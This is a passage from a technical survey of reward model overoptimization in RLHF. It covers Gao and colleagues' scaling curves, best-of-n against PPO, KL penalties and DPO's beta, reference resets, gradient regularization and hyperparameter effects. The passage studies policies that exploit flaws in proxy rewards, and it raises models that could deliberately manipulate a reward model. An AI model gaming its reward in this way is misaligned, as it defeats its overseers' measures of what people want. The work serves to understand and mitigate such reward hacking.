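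Aminian and colleagues then tested whether soft selection prevents overoptimization. A 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model answered prompts designed to provoke unsafe replies, one of two reward models selected among the answers, and a judge model supplied the gold score. With the weaker reward model, quality fell at large n, and soft selection reduced the decline. This is consistent with their theory, which predicts that softening helps when the proxy reward is wrong and lowers reward when it is right. However, the theory compares upper bounds on the loss, and a smaller upper bound does not prove that a method does better in a given case.

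Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, took 60,000 responses to one prompt and built a proxy that equaled the true reward except among the top-scoring responses, where a higher proxy score meant a lower true reward. With only the top 5% reversed, a well-chosen temperature gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50. They also propose drawing the number of candidates from a Poisson distribution, which comes within 0.007 nats of the ideal tradeoff if one first converts the scores to ranks. Choosing the right n or λ, however, requires gold scores for a sample of responses, and these are scarce where overoptimization is a problem.

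### The experiment of 2022

Gao and colleagues used the prompts from InstructGPT and models of the GPT-3 family. The main policy, which had 1.2 billion parameters and was already fine-tuned on human demonstrations, generated pairs of responses to the same prompt. The researchers always labeled the response with the higher gold model score as preferred, so the labels contained no noise. They had also tried drawing the labels at random, with probabilities based on the score gap, and found the results noisier. They used 90,000 of the 100,000 resulting comparisons to train the proxies and the rest for validation.

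All scores were shifted so that the starting policy averaged zero, and the gold scores were scaled to a variance of one, so a gold reward of 1 is a gain of one standard deviation. PPO ran without a KL penalty in all experiments but one, so the KL grew throughout training.

With d = √KL, two simple curves fitted the gold reward:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{PPO}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d).$$

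The positive constants a and b differ between the two methods and between proxies. In both curves, a represents the initial benefit and b the damage that builds up with distance. Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at d = a/2b. For PPO it is a − b − b log d, so the peak is at $d = e^{a/b-1}$.

| | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | $a/2b$ | $e^{a/b-1}$ |
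| Gold reward at the peak | $a^2/4b$ | $b\,e^{a/b-1}$ |
| Distance d at which the whole gain is gone | $a/b$ | $e^{a/b}$ |

The gold score for best-of-n peaks at a distance of d = a/2b, which a caption in the paper wrongly gives as the maximum score itself. Best-of-n loses its whole gain once d is double its value at the peak, or the KL is quadruple. PPO loses its own once d is 2.7 times its value at the peak, or the KL is 7.4 times.

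Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats of KL, and only then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000. The curve predicted the new results well. They also fitted the PPO curve to low-KL data and extended it to higher KL, but this was a weaker test because they had already seen the high-KL results when they chose the form.

The PPO curve has a known defect near the origin, where its slope is infinite. The constant a in the PPO formula is therefore the gold reward at d = 1, not the starting slope, and measuring KL in bits would change its value. A version with log(1 + d) removes the defect but extrapolated much worse. Another version, with a power of d in place of the logarithm, needs a third constant, and the best fits gave such a small power that the curve was almost logarithmic anyway. The proxy reward was harder to describe than the gold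 reward. It eventually grew roughly linearly with d, but no simple formula predicted it well.

Both fitted curves have exactly one peak because of their algebra, but this shape does not hold for every true reward. Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that under best-of-n, the average of any bounded true reward either moves in one direction as n grows or changes direction exactly once, which is too broad. A counterexample is a true reward that is 1 for responses between the 50th and 90th percentiles of proxy score and for the top 0.1%, and 0 elsewhere. Its average is 0.61 at n = 3, falls to 0.05 at n = 44 and climbs to 0.99 at n = 5,000. The theorem's conclusion does hold if the true reward, plotted against the proxy percentile, changes direction at most once. This is plausible for many proxies, but a decline seen at moderate n does not by itself rule out a later recovery.

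### Size, data and retraining

Larger proxies were safer to optimize. For best-of-n, both constants changed smoothly, roughly in line with the logarithm of the reward model's parameter count. For PPO, the same value of a worked for every proxy size, and only b fell as the proxy grew. Small changes in b have a large effect on the PPO peak because b appears in an exponent. With a = 1, lowering b from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 to 20 nats and raises its height from 1.36 to 1.79 (these constants are illustrative, not fitted).

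More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Repeating the same data helped less than adding new data. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons left the validation loss at 0.684, compared with 0.693 for guessing, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655. The two constants did not follow a clean law as the amount of data changed. Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with the same validation loss would be equally robust to optimization, regardless of their sizes and datasets, but found only weak evidence for this.

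Policy size made surprisingly little difference to overoptimization. The gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for the 1.2-billion-parameter and 6-billion-parameter policies, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly the same, although one might expect the stronger model to find the proxy's flaws sooner. The larger policy started from a higher gold reward and gained less from optimization. These results are weak evidence at most, since they cover only two policy sizes.

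The paper links the two constants to two kinds of Goodhart effect. Independent noise in the proxy, which slows the gain without reversing it, affects *a*. If the policy moves to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data, the proxy can become actively misleading, which affects *b*. A reader of the forum summary by leogao, the paper's first author, doubted that the effects separate so neatly. Gao replied that some of the noise effect can be separated cleanly but that the rest is "a bit blurry".

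On these assumptions the PPO curve also predicts the benefit of retraining the reward model during a run. Suppose k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, with a fresh proxy each time and the same constants. The total is

$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\Big(a - b\log\frac{d}{k}\Big) = d\,(a - b\log d) + b\,d\log k,$$

so retraining adds b d log k. The distances add up in this way only if every round pushes the policy in the same direction, as in the earlier example of a bell curve shifted twice. The prediction must also fail at some point, because it promises unlimited gains from ever more rounds. Gao and colleagues did not test it.

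### PPO against best-of-n, and the effect of a penalty

Gao and colleagues give an intuitive explanation for why PPO uses so much more KL than best-of-n. Best-of-n only searches among responses that the starting policy already writes, and its KL grows with the logarithm of n. PPO builds each change on the previous one, and its KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL is suitable for comparing the amount of optimization within one method but should not be used to compare it between methods. The phrase "not all nats are equal" in the OpenAI post makes the same point.

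The two methods looked more alike when compared at equal proxy reward, but their curves still differed. PPO reached a higher peak gold reward than best-of-n, but before that peak it needed a larger rise in proxy reward to reach the same gold reward.

The one experiment with a KL penalty used 1.2-billion-parameter policies, a proxy of the same size, and several penalty weights. A stronger penalty made the KL level off earlier. It also raised the proxy reward at any given KL, but not the gold reward, so stopping an unpenalized run at the right point would have worked just as well. Gao later wrote in the forum discussion that he was less confident in this result than in the others because it was sensitive to hyperparameters. He guessed that the proxy reward was higher because penalized runs take many more steps to reach the same KL, which gives the policy more time to exploit the proxy. Later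 tests of penalties have given mixed results, which the next section covers.

### Limits and later replications

Because the gold reward is simulated, the experiment measures only the damage from optimizing an imperfect copy of the gold model. It leaves out the mismatch between labels and what people really want, which Gao suggested in the forum post may account for most of the difficulty of specifying good goals. The proxy and gold models also come from the same family and may share blind spots, which would make the proxy look safer than it is.

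One of the paper's prompts, the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", shows how imperfect the gold model was. With n = 10, the proxy selected "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With n = 100, it selected an answer about a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34. With n = 30,000, it selected one about potholes, which had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge. The curves are smooth only because they average over many prompts. Repeated answers are also likely for a riddle like this at such large n, so the formula probably overstates the KL there.

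Gao and colleagues mostly kept the default PPO settings and used a single set of prompts, though WebGPT gave visually similar results. They warn that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the curves may not hold for models that can.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the experiment with open models: a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia policy, proxy reward models of 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model trained on human preferences. They reproduced the broad trends with reward model size and data, but not the constants. Best-of-n barely overoptimized at up to 12,500 candidates until they flipped 25% of the training labels, roughly the rate at which human labellers disagree. Generating and scoring the candidates for 1,000 prompts took about 700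 GPU-hours, which explains why few groups sample more candidates.

Their results also suggest that validation loss does not predict robustness. Among five reward models that differed only in random seed, the one with the highest loss did not overoptimize, while others with lower losses did. When they scored each response by the lowest of the five rewards, or subtracted a penalty for disagreement among the five, best-of-n no longer overoptimized within the tested range.

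Coste and colleagues plot PPO at KL values up to 150, against 8.4 for best-of-n, but the two scales are not comparable. They estimated KL for PPO by averaging half the squared log-ratio, which is the biased k2 estimator. If the log-ratio of every response were about 17, the true KL would be about 17 nats, but k2 would give about 150. The estimator could therefore account for some of the apparent gap between the methods.

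Rafailov and colleagues later fitted curves of the same kind as the PPO curve for direct alignment algorithms (see the section on the number of updates). Gao and colleagues left open the question of data, which Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) recently answered for best-of-n in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and Qwen3 proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They scored 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold reward at any n.

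This peak grew like √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. If it were strictly proportional to √(log M), 500 times as much data would raise the peak by only 40%. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. But log M explained 99.0%, and it fit slightly better than √(log M) when the labels were noisy, so we cannot distinguish the two logarithmic laws using that proxy's data. For the larger proxies, √(log M) fit better than log M when the labels were free of noise.

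Aouad and colleagues derive the law from a simple model in which gold rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For a KL budget K, they prove that

$$\text{gold reward gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The K in the bound comes from the limit on movement and explains the early rise with √KL. The other term arises because M comparisons can involve at most 2M responses, and the data contain no information about the rest. The practical advice is to let the KL budget grow with the logarithm of the amount of preference data, since a larger budget can bring no further gain.

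The model explains why gold reward rises and has a ceiling, but not why it falls. Its proofs assume that the proxy is the best possible estimate given the data. Average gold reward then always equals average proxy reward, so optimizing harder never lowers it. Aouad and colleagues also did not train any policies or refit the 2022 curves. They imitated reinforcement learning by reweighting the 8,192 sampled responses, which cannot move a policy more than log 8,192 ≈ 9 nats from the reference.

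## The KL penalty

Reinforcement learning on a learned reward usually includes a penalty on the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy. The penalty's coefficient, β, determines the target policy, but the policy a run produces also depends on the optimizer, the number of updates and the method. Papers differ on whether a larger β means more optimization pressure or less.

### The objective and its optimum

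For a prompt $x$, penalized training maximizes

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

As in the earlier examples, the best policy multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$. Dividing by the total, $Z(x)$, makes the results add up to 1:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

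Taking logarithms gives $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z$. Substituting this for the reward in the objective, the reference policy cancels:

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on the policy, and the KL divergence in the second is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the unique optimum. It also lies on the reward–KL frontier, because a policy with the same KL from the reference and a higher average reward would have a higher J than π\*, which is impossible.

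Suppose 10% of the reference policy's answers to a prompt have a reward of 1 and the rest have a reward of 0. The optimal policy multiplies the weight of the good answers by $e^{1/\beta}$.

| β | Answers with reward 1 | KL from the reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 10% | 0 |
| 1 | 23% | 0.073 |
| 0.5 | 45% | 0.41 |
| 0.25 | 86% | 1.58 |
| 0.125 | 99.7% | 2.28 |

The first halving of β raises the KL 5.6-fold, the second 3.9-fold, and the third 1.4-fold. The KL cannot exceed log 10 = 2.30 nats here, because a policy that gives only good answers cannot increase its reward further. The effect of changing β therefore depends on its starting value and on how the reference policy's rewards are distributed.

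The formula raises the probability of every response that the proxy scores highly, including those it scores too high by mistake. The penalty limits how far the policy moves but does not correct errors in the reward. It can fail altogether if the proxy's errors have heavy tails, as a later section explains.

The KL penalty can also preserve qualities that the reward leaves out. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained GPT-2 to continue stories in a happy or vividly descriptive style. The labellers judged only the style, and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

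The same paper compared PPO with the best possible reward at each KL. The researchers estimated this optimum by drawing many continuations from the reference policy and reweighting them by $e^{r/\beta}$, with a sentiment classifier as the reward. After 2 million training continuations, the number used in their main experiments, PPO's reward was still well below the estimate. Longer training closed most of the gap.

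### Fixed coefficients and controllers

The simplest approach keeps β constant. Ziegler and colleagues used 0.1 for summaries of news articles and 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues found that human ratings were poor when β was 0 or 2 and best when it was about 0.01 to 0.02. These values do not carry over to other projects, because the effect of β depends on the reward scale.

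A constant β does not guarantee a constant KL even within one project. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL values, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments they therefore chose a target KL and let a controller adjust β after each step:

$$e_t = \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}_t - \mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\right), \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + 0.1\,e_t).$$

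With a target of 10 nats and a current KL of 11, the relative error is 0.1 and β rises by 1%. At a KL of 15 nats the error would be 0.5, but the formula caps it at 0.2, so β rises by 2%. Doubling β takes at least 35 steps. The targets were 10 nats for happy continuations and 6 for descriptive ones.

With a controller, the experimenter sets a target KL and the controller adjusts β during the run. Two runs can therefore end at the same KL with different values of β. The sentiment experiment in *Direct Preference Optimization* varied the target KL for PPO (3, 6, 9 and 12 nats) and β for DPO (0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5). These settings are not comparable, so the paper plots both methods against measured KL.

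An adaptive KL controller can also make the penalty too strong. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) describes a PPO run with an adaptive coefficient that started at 0.05. The reward began to fall midway because the policy had moved far from its starting point and the growing KL term came to dominate the reward. Without KL control, PPO reached a higher reward at a much higher KL. The falling score came from the reward model, so the drop was a side effect of the penalty, not evidence of overoptimization.

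### PPO's limit on each update

PPO has another restraint, which applies between successive policies. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, define $\rho$ as the ratio of a token's probability under the new policy to its probability under the policy that generated it. With A as the advantage, which is how much better the outcome was than expected, PPO maximizes the average of

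$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big), \qquad \text{typically with } \epsilon = 0.2.$$

If a token led to a good result, raising its probability improves the objective only until that probability has risen by 20%. The next round starts from the new probability, so a token that starts at 1% and rises by 20% in every round reaches 6% after 10 rounds and 38% after 20. The story-continuation runs by Ziegler and colleagues had about 2,000 rounds, so clipping alone allows a very large total change.

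Schulman and colleagues also tried penalizing the KL from the previous policy. They doubled the coefficient β when an update's KL was more than 1.5 times its target and halved it when the KL was less than the target divided by 1.5. They compared methods on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaling scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping averaged 0.82, the best adaptive penalty 0.74 and the best fixed penalty 0.72. With neither clipping nor a penalty, the average was −0.39.

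Colletti and Holzinger (2026) proved in *KLip-PPO* that a KL penalty can exactly reproduce the gradient of PPO's clipping if its coefficient varies from sample to sample and jumps at the edge of the allowed range. Clipping therefore differs from the usual RLHF penalty mainly in which policy it measures movement from.

Limiting each update also slows the drift from the initial policy. Gao and colleagues noted this effect in their runs without a KL penalty. The slower drift seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty did, and they could not explain why.

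### What β means in DPO

DPO uses the expression for the reward derived above, $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z$. Computing Z would require a sum over every possible response, but Z is the same for both responses in a pair, so it cancels from the reward difference in the Bradley–Terry model. Write $y_w$ for the chosen response, $y_l$ for the rejected one, and

$$h = \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

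for the gap between their log-ratios. The DPO loss for the pair is then $-\log \sigma(\beta h)$.

Suppose many judges compare two responses and 73% prefer the same one, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1. The average loss is lowest when βh = 1, so the target for h is 2 nats at β = 0.5 and 10 nats at β = 0.1. A smaller β means a larger change, as in reinforcement learning.

Most datasets contain only one judgement per pair, however, and the loss on a single judgement keeps falling as h grows, so that pair alone sets no finite target for h. Instead, β determines how quickly the gradient shrinks as h grows. The gradient of the loss with respect to h is −βσ(−βh). At h = 10, the factor σ(−βh) has dropped from 0.5 to 0.27 if β = 0.1, but only to 0.475 if β = 0.01. The β in front has the opposite effect, making the initial gradient ten times smaller at β = 0.01 than at β = 0.1, but Adam, the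 usual optimizer, rescales gradients and cancels much of that difference.

Even policies that reach the target for h can differ in their KL from the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy gives the chosen and the rejected response a probability of 1% each, and all other responses share the remaining 98%. Training can reach h = 2 by raising the chosen response to 7.4%, which gives a KL of 0.086 nats. It can also reach h = 2 by cutting the rejected response to 0.14%, which gives a KL of 0.006 nats, about one fourteenth as much. The DPO loss on this pair is the same in both cases.

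DPO can also lower the probability of both responses, as long as the rejected one falls further. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that this often happens in practice. The lost probability goes to responses outside the pair, which do not enter the loss. DPO does not sample from the policy during training, so it does not measure the resulting KL. This helps explain why Kruzhilov could find the largest KL at an intermediate β.

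The optimal policy for one β can be used to compute the optimum for another. Since π\* is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$, squaring each ratio $\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and rescaling gives the optimum for half the β. In the earlier example, this turns the 23% policy into the 45% one. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) uses this idea token by token to estimate the policy at a slightly different β, then adjusts β separately for each training pair. The estimate needs no extra pass through the policy or the reference model, because DPO already computes both sets of probabilities. But it assumes that the current policy is close to optimal for its β, which is doubtful early in training.

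### Opposite readings of the same letter

The letter β has several other meanings in this literature. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (Çağatan and Akgün, 2025) also uses it for the weight on a bonus for randomness. Rafailov and colleagues use it for both the DPO setting and a constant in their fitted overoptimization curve.

| Source | Role of β | Effect of a larger β |
|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues; *Direct Preference Optimization* | Weight on KL from the reference policy | The optimum lies closer to the reference |
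| Schulman and colleagues | Weight on KL from the previous policy | Smaller updates |
| Çağatan and Akgün | Weight on the entropy bonus, in some runs | More reward for unlikely responses |
| Rafailov and colleagues | Fitted constant in the curve of quality against √KL | Quality peaks at a lower KL |

A disagreement about the direction of β's effect is harder to spot than a change in its definition. In *The Viscosity of Logic*, Pollanen (2026) uses the ordinary DPO loss but describes a larger β as higher "alignment pressure", reasoning that β scales the preference term. By the usual derivation, a larger β puts the optimum closer to the reference, which means less pressure. The paper's discussion later suggests that the KL effect may dominate at high β and constrain the updates, which is the standard reading. Pollanen's description has some basis early in training, when the raw gradient is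 proportional to β, but it does not describe the optimum.

The experiment trained three 7-billion-parameter models (Mistral, Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5) at 13 values of β from 0.0005 to 0.1. Each run had 200 steps with four pairs per step and updated only a small set of added weights. Fourteen test items, called probes, then measured whether the model gave a correct answer a higher probability per token than an incorrect one. Three probes tested logic, three arithmetic, four formatting, two sycophancy and two negation.

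In the main Mistral run, the average logic score was positive only at β = 0.008, 0.010 and 0.012, and negative at the other ten values, including 0.009. Pollanen calls this narrow band a phase transition. Llama 2's logic score stayed negative near β = 0.01 even when Pollanen varied the learning rate 20-fold, and Qwen's score changed smoothly.

The evidence for such a band is weak. The positive scores ranged from 0.04 to 0.16, while the standard deviation across five seeds at β = 0.006 was about 0.13. At β = 0.010, the three logic items scored −0.62, 2.38 and −1.62, so the average was positive only because of one item. The paper warns that the sign can flip between seeds. It also says mathematics accuracy peaks at β = 0.02 while logic is "strongly negative", but its table gives a logic score of −0.02 at that β.

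Pollanen also tested whether the training path matters. One group of runs used 200 steps at β = 0.01. Another used 200 steps at β = 0.02, then 200 at β = 0.01. Over five seeds, the average logic score was 0.29 for the direct path and −0.12 for the longer one (p = 0.032 in a paired t-test). Pollanen concludes that exposure to a higher β causes lasting damage. But the longer path had twice as many steps, so extra training could account for the whole difference, and there was no group trained for 400 steps at β = 0.01 to rule this out.

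The reported preference margins can't be used to tell which runs moved furthest. For Mistral, the final margin was 1.4 at β = 0.0005 and 8.3 at β = 0.1. DPO's implicit reward is β times the log-ratio, so a margin between two implicit rewards also includes the factor β and can be larger at a larger β without more movement. The paper does not state whether its margins include this factor.

| β | Reported margin | h if the margin excludes β | h if the margin includes β |
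|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 1.4 | 1.4 nats | 2,800 nats |
| 0.01 | 5.3 | 5.3 nats | 530 nats |
| 0.1 | 8.3 | 8.3 nats | 83 nats |

The gap grows about sixfold across the sweep if the margins exclude β, but shrinks by a factor of 34 if they include it. A gap of 2,800 nats would be enormous for 200 short steps, but its size alone doesn't rule it out. Neither reading gives the KL, since the same gap on a pair can occur with very different amounts of movement elsewhere. The strong negative correlation Pollanen found between margin and logic score in Llama 2 (r = −0.91) is also hard to interpret as an effect of pressure.

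### Does a penalty do more than stop training early?

In the 2022 experiments by Gao and colleagues, a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping an unpenalized run earlier. If this holds generally, tuning β is just a convenient way of choosing when to stop.

Çağatan and Akgün compared the usual KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, a measure of how spread out the policy's probabilities are. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using RLOO, a method that compares each response's reward with those of other responses to the same prompt. They used GPT-4o-mini to compare the results with human-written summaries. One set of runs had the KL penalty with β = 0.05. The others had the entropy bonus, which requires no reference policy and adds $-\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log \pi(y \mid x)$ to the score of a response with |y| tokens.

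With the KL penalty, training was stable at all three model sizes at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. At the same rate, the 1-billion and 6.9-billion models trained with an entropy bonus quickly overoptimized. Both were stable at 10⁻⁷, but the 1-billion model did about equally well without the bonus, so the improvement came from the lower learning rate. The 2.8-billion model did not improve on its supervised starting point at any of six entropy weights, even at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁸, a twentieth of the rate that worked with the KL penalty.

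Çağatan and Akgün attribute the difference to a missing restoring force. Suppose the policy assigns a probability of 10⁻¹² to both a fluent summary and a garbled one, while the reference assigns 10⁻¹⁰ to the fluent one and 10⁻³⁰ to the garbled one. If the summaries are equally long, the entropy bonus is the same for both. The log-ratio in the KL penalty is −4.6 for the fluent summary and 41 for the garbled one, so only the KL penalty pushes the policy away from garbled text.

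Even when the researchers tightened clipping by cutting ε from 0.2 to 0.0001, the KL between successive policies of the 2.8-billion-parameter model still grew until the model overoptimized. They also reversed the sign of the entropy bonus so that it rewarded more predictable text. This prevented overoptimization in the 1-billion-parameter model at two of the six weights, but no weight gave a stable improvement in the 2.8-billion-parameter model.

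However, the two kinds of regularization were not equally strong, because the entropy term is divided by the length of the response and the KL term is not. For a 50-token summary, even the largest entropy weight of 0.5 changes the score by 0.01 per nat of log-probability, compared with 0.05 for the KL penalty. Some of the failures may be due to the weak entropy bonus as well as the missing reference model. Each setting also had only one seed.

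The study shows that a KL penalty permits much higher learning rates without collapse. This is compatible with the early-stopping result, because the study did not compare penalized and unpenalized runs at equal KL. The study's results fit less well with another 2022 finding, that gold reward peaked at nearly the same KL for two policy sizes. In this study, the 2.8-billion model was severely overoptimized at KL values where the smaller and larger models were not, though with single seeds this could be chance.

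Ackermann and colleagues ran a more direct test. They also used Reddit summaries, with an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model as the gold reward, and trained Pythia and Qwen 2.5 models with a variant of GRPO. In some runs, they made the current policy the new reference every 200 steps, a method called reference resets.

In theory, resetting the reference should have the same effect as lowering β. If the first round converges, its policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$. Using that policy as the reference for another round gives $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{2r/\beta}$, and i rounds give $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{ir/\beta}$, which is the optimum for a single run with penalty β/i. In the earlier example, four rounds at β = 1 give 86% good answers, the same as one run at β = 0.25.

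In practice, the results differed. The gold model's win rate against human-written summaries was as follows:

| Model | GRPO, fixed reference | GRPO, reference resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

For Pythia 1B, resets also gave a higher gold reward than any fixed β when plotted against KL from the initial model. The fixed values ranged from 0.03 to 0.08, and those used with resets ranged from 0.2 to 0.4. Seven rounds at 0.3 correspond to a single penalty of about 0.04, so the fixed runs covered the relevant range. The researchers then kept the original reference and lowered the penalty to β/i in round i, which has the same theoretical optimum as resets. This schedule clearly beat a fixed β but did not match resets.

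These results conflict with the idea that gold reward depends only on KL. Different ways of applying the penalty led to different gold rewards at the same KL divergence from the initial model. Gao and colleagues varied only the size of a fixed coefficient, so their result may still hold for penalties of that kind.

Ackermann and colleagues attribute the benefit to flatter optima. They argue that sharp peaks in the proxy reward, where small changes to the policy's weights make the score collapse, often come from errors in the reward model. After each reset, the gradient grew and the reward climbed quickly. Once the reward levelled off, the gradient shrank and the reward model became more accurate on the policy's own responses. Longer rounds worked better, which fits this account.

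They then penalized the size of the gradient directly. Their method, gradient regularization, computes the gradient, shifts the weights slightly along it, computes the gradient again, and uses the difference to steer training toward flatter regions. It needs no reference policy. On general instructions from the AlpacaFarm dataset, with GPT-4.1 Nano as the judge, the win rates against reference answers were:

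| Training | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model only | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No regularization | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| Reference resets with KL penalty | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularization | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

All of these runs used early stopping based on the win rate during training. The unregularized runs still fell 4 to 9 percentage points short of the penalized ones, which suggests that a KL penalty does more than stop a run early. This is the clearest evidence against the 2022 result, but the comparison somewhat favors the penalty because the researchers could pick the best of several values of β and had no equivalent setting to tune in the unregularized runs.

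The advantage of gradient regularization over the KL penalty is less certain. The researchers put the KL penalty in the loss, where Shah and colleagues had found that it produced worse models than in the reward. The learning rates also differed, at 5 × 10⁻⁶ for gradient regularization and 3 × 10⁻⁶ for the other methods, though the researchers tuned both. When they repeated the whole process three times for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, gradient regularization helped most with the weaker reward models, and resets did slightly better with the strongest. The supporting theory assumes continuous actions, whereas language models produce discrete tokens, and a flat optimum can still be wrong.

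Whether a KL penalty helps also depends on the source of the reward. Ackermann and colleagues trained Qwen models on school mathematics problems, with either a program or a small language model checking the answers. When the language model checked them, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's true accuracy ended at 1.9% without regularization and 55.5% with a KL penalty. When the program checked them, it ended at 72.9% without regularization and 72.4% with the penalty, and the penalty reduced the 0.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 52.1% to 44.2%.

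Lambert writes in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* that developers moved from adaptive controllers for the KL penalty to a small fixed coefficient, β, and that many recipes for reasoning models and agents now omit the penalty. GLM-5 was trained without it to speed up learning, and Kimi K3 was trained without a reference policy. In TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and the developers set β to zero. A penalty toward the initial model does not address the main source of instability for such agents, which is drift between the policy being trained and the slightly different one that generates the responses.

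## Number of updates, learning rate and early stopping

When a recipe omits the KL penalty, the number and size of the updates largely determine how far the policy moves. The step count alone is a poor measure of that distance.

### What one update does

An update computes the gradient of the loss on a batch of examples and moves the model's weights a short way in the direction that lowers the loss. In plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the move equals the learning rate times the gradient. Adam and RMSProp, which are more common for language models, divide the gradient by a running estimate of its typical size, so the learning rate largely determines how far each weight moves.

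The factor β in the DPO gradient therefore matters more under SGD. Kruzhilov found that the first gradient under SGD was proportional to β to within about 2% over a 20-fold range of β, so halving β halves the first step, as halving the learning rate would.

For a given number of updates, batch size and dataset size determine how often the model sees each example. In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), one pass through 6,766 comparisons takes 52 updates at a batch size of 128. Rafailov and colleagues used the same batch size on about 92,000 comparisons, where one pass takes about 719 updates. A run of 104 updates therefore makes two passes through the first dataset but covers only about a seventh of the second.

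In online training, PPO usually makes several passes over each batch of responses before the policy generates new ones. If the software splits a batch into four parts and makes four passes over it, one "step" in a paper may mean 16 gradient updates. Methods such as GRPO draw several responses per prompt, so a batch of 512 responses could cover 64 prompts with 8 responses each, or 8 prompts with 64 each.

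The learning rate usually changes during a run as well. Suppose it falls linearly to zero over 1,000 updates. The learning rates of the first 250 updates add up to the equivalent of about 219 updates at the initial rate. In a run planned for 250 updates, with the rate falling linearly to zero by the end, they add up to only 125. A checkpoint from a quarter of the way through a long run is therefore not equivalent to the end of a run a quarter as long.

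The choice of hyperparameters can determine whether preference training helps at all. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on a grid of learning rates and values of β. For the 4-billion model, the best and worst settings were about 295 Elo points apart, so a judge would prefer the better model's answer 84.5% of the time. DPO's total gain over the supervised model was 176 points, and the worst settings left the model worse than before training.

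Good settings did not carry over between datasets either. For the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models, the setting that scored best on the Dolci dataset scored worst on UltraFeedback, where the highest learning rate in the grid did best. The UltraFeedback runs lasted about 480 updates, against about 2,000 for Dolci, and shorter runs plausibly need a higher learning rate. But differences in the data could also explain the result, as could random variation, since each setting was run with only one seed.

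### How KL grows during a run

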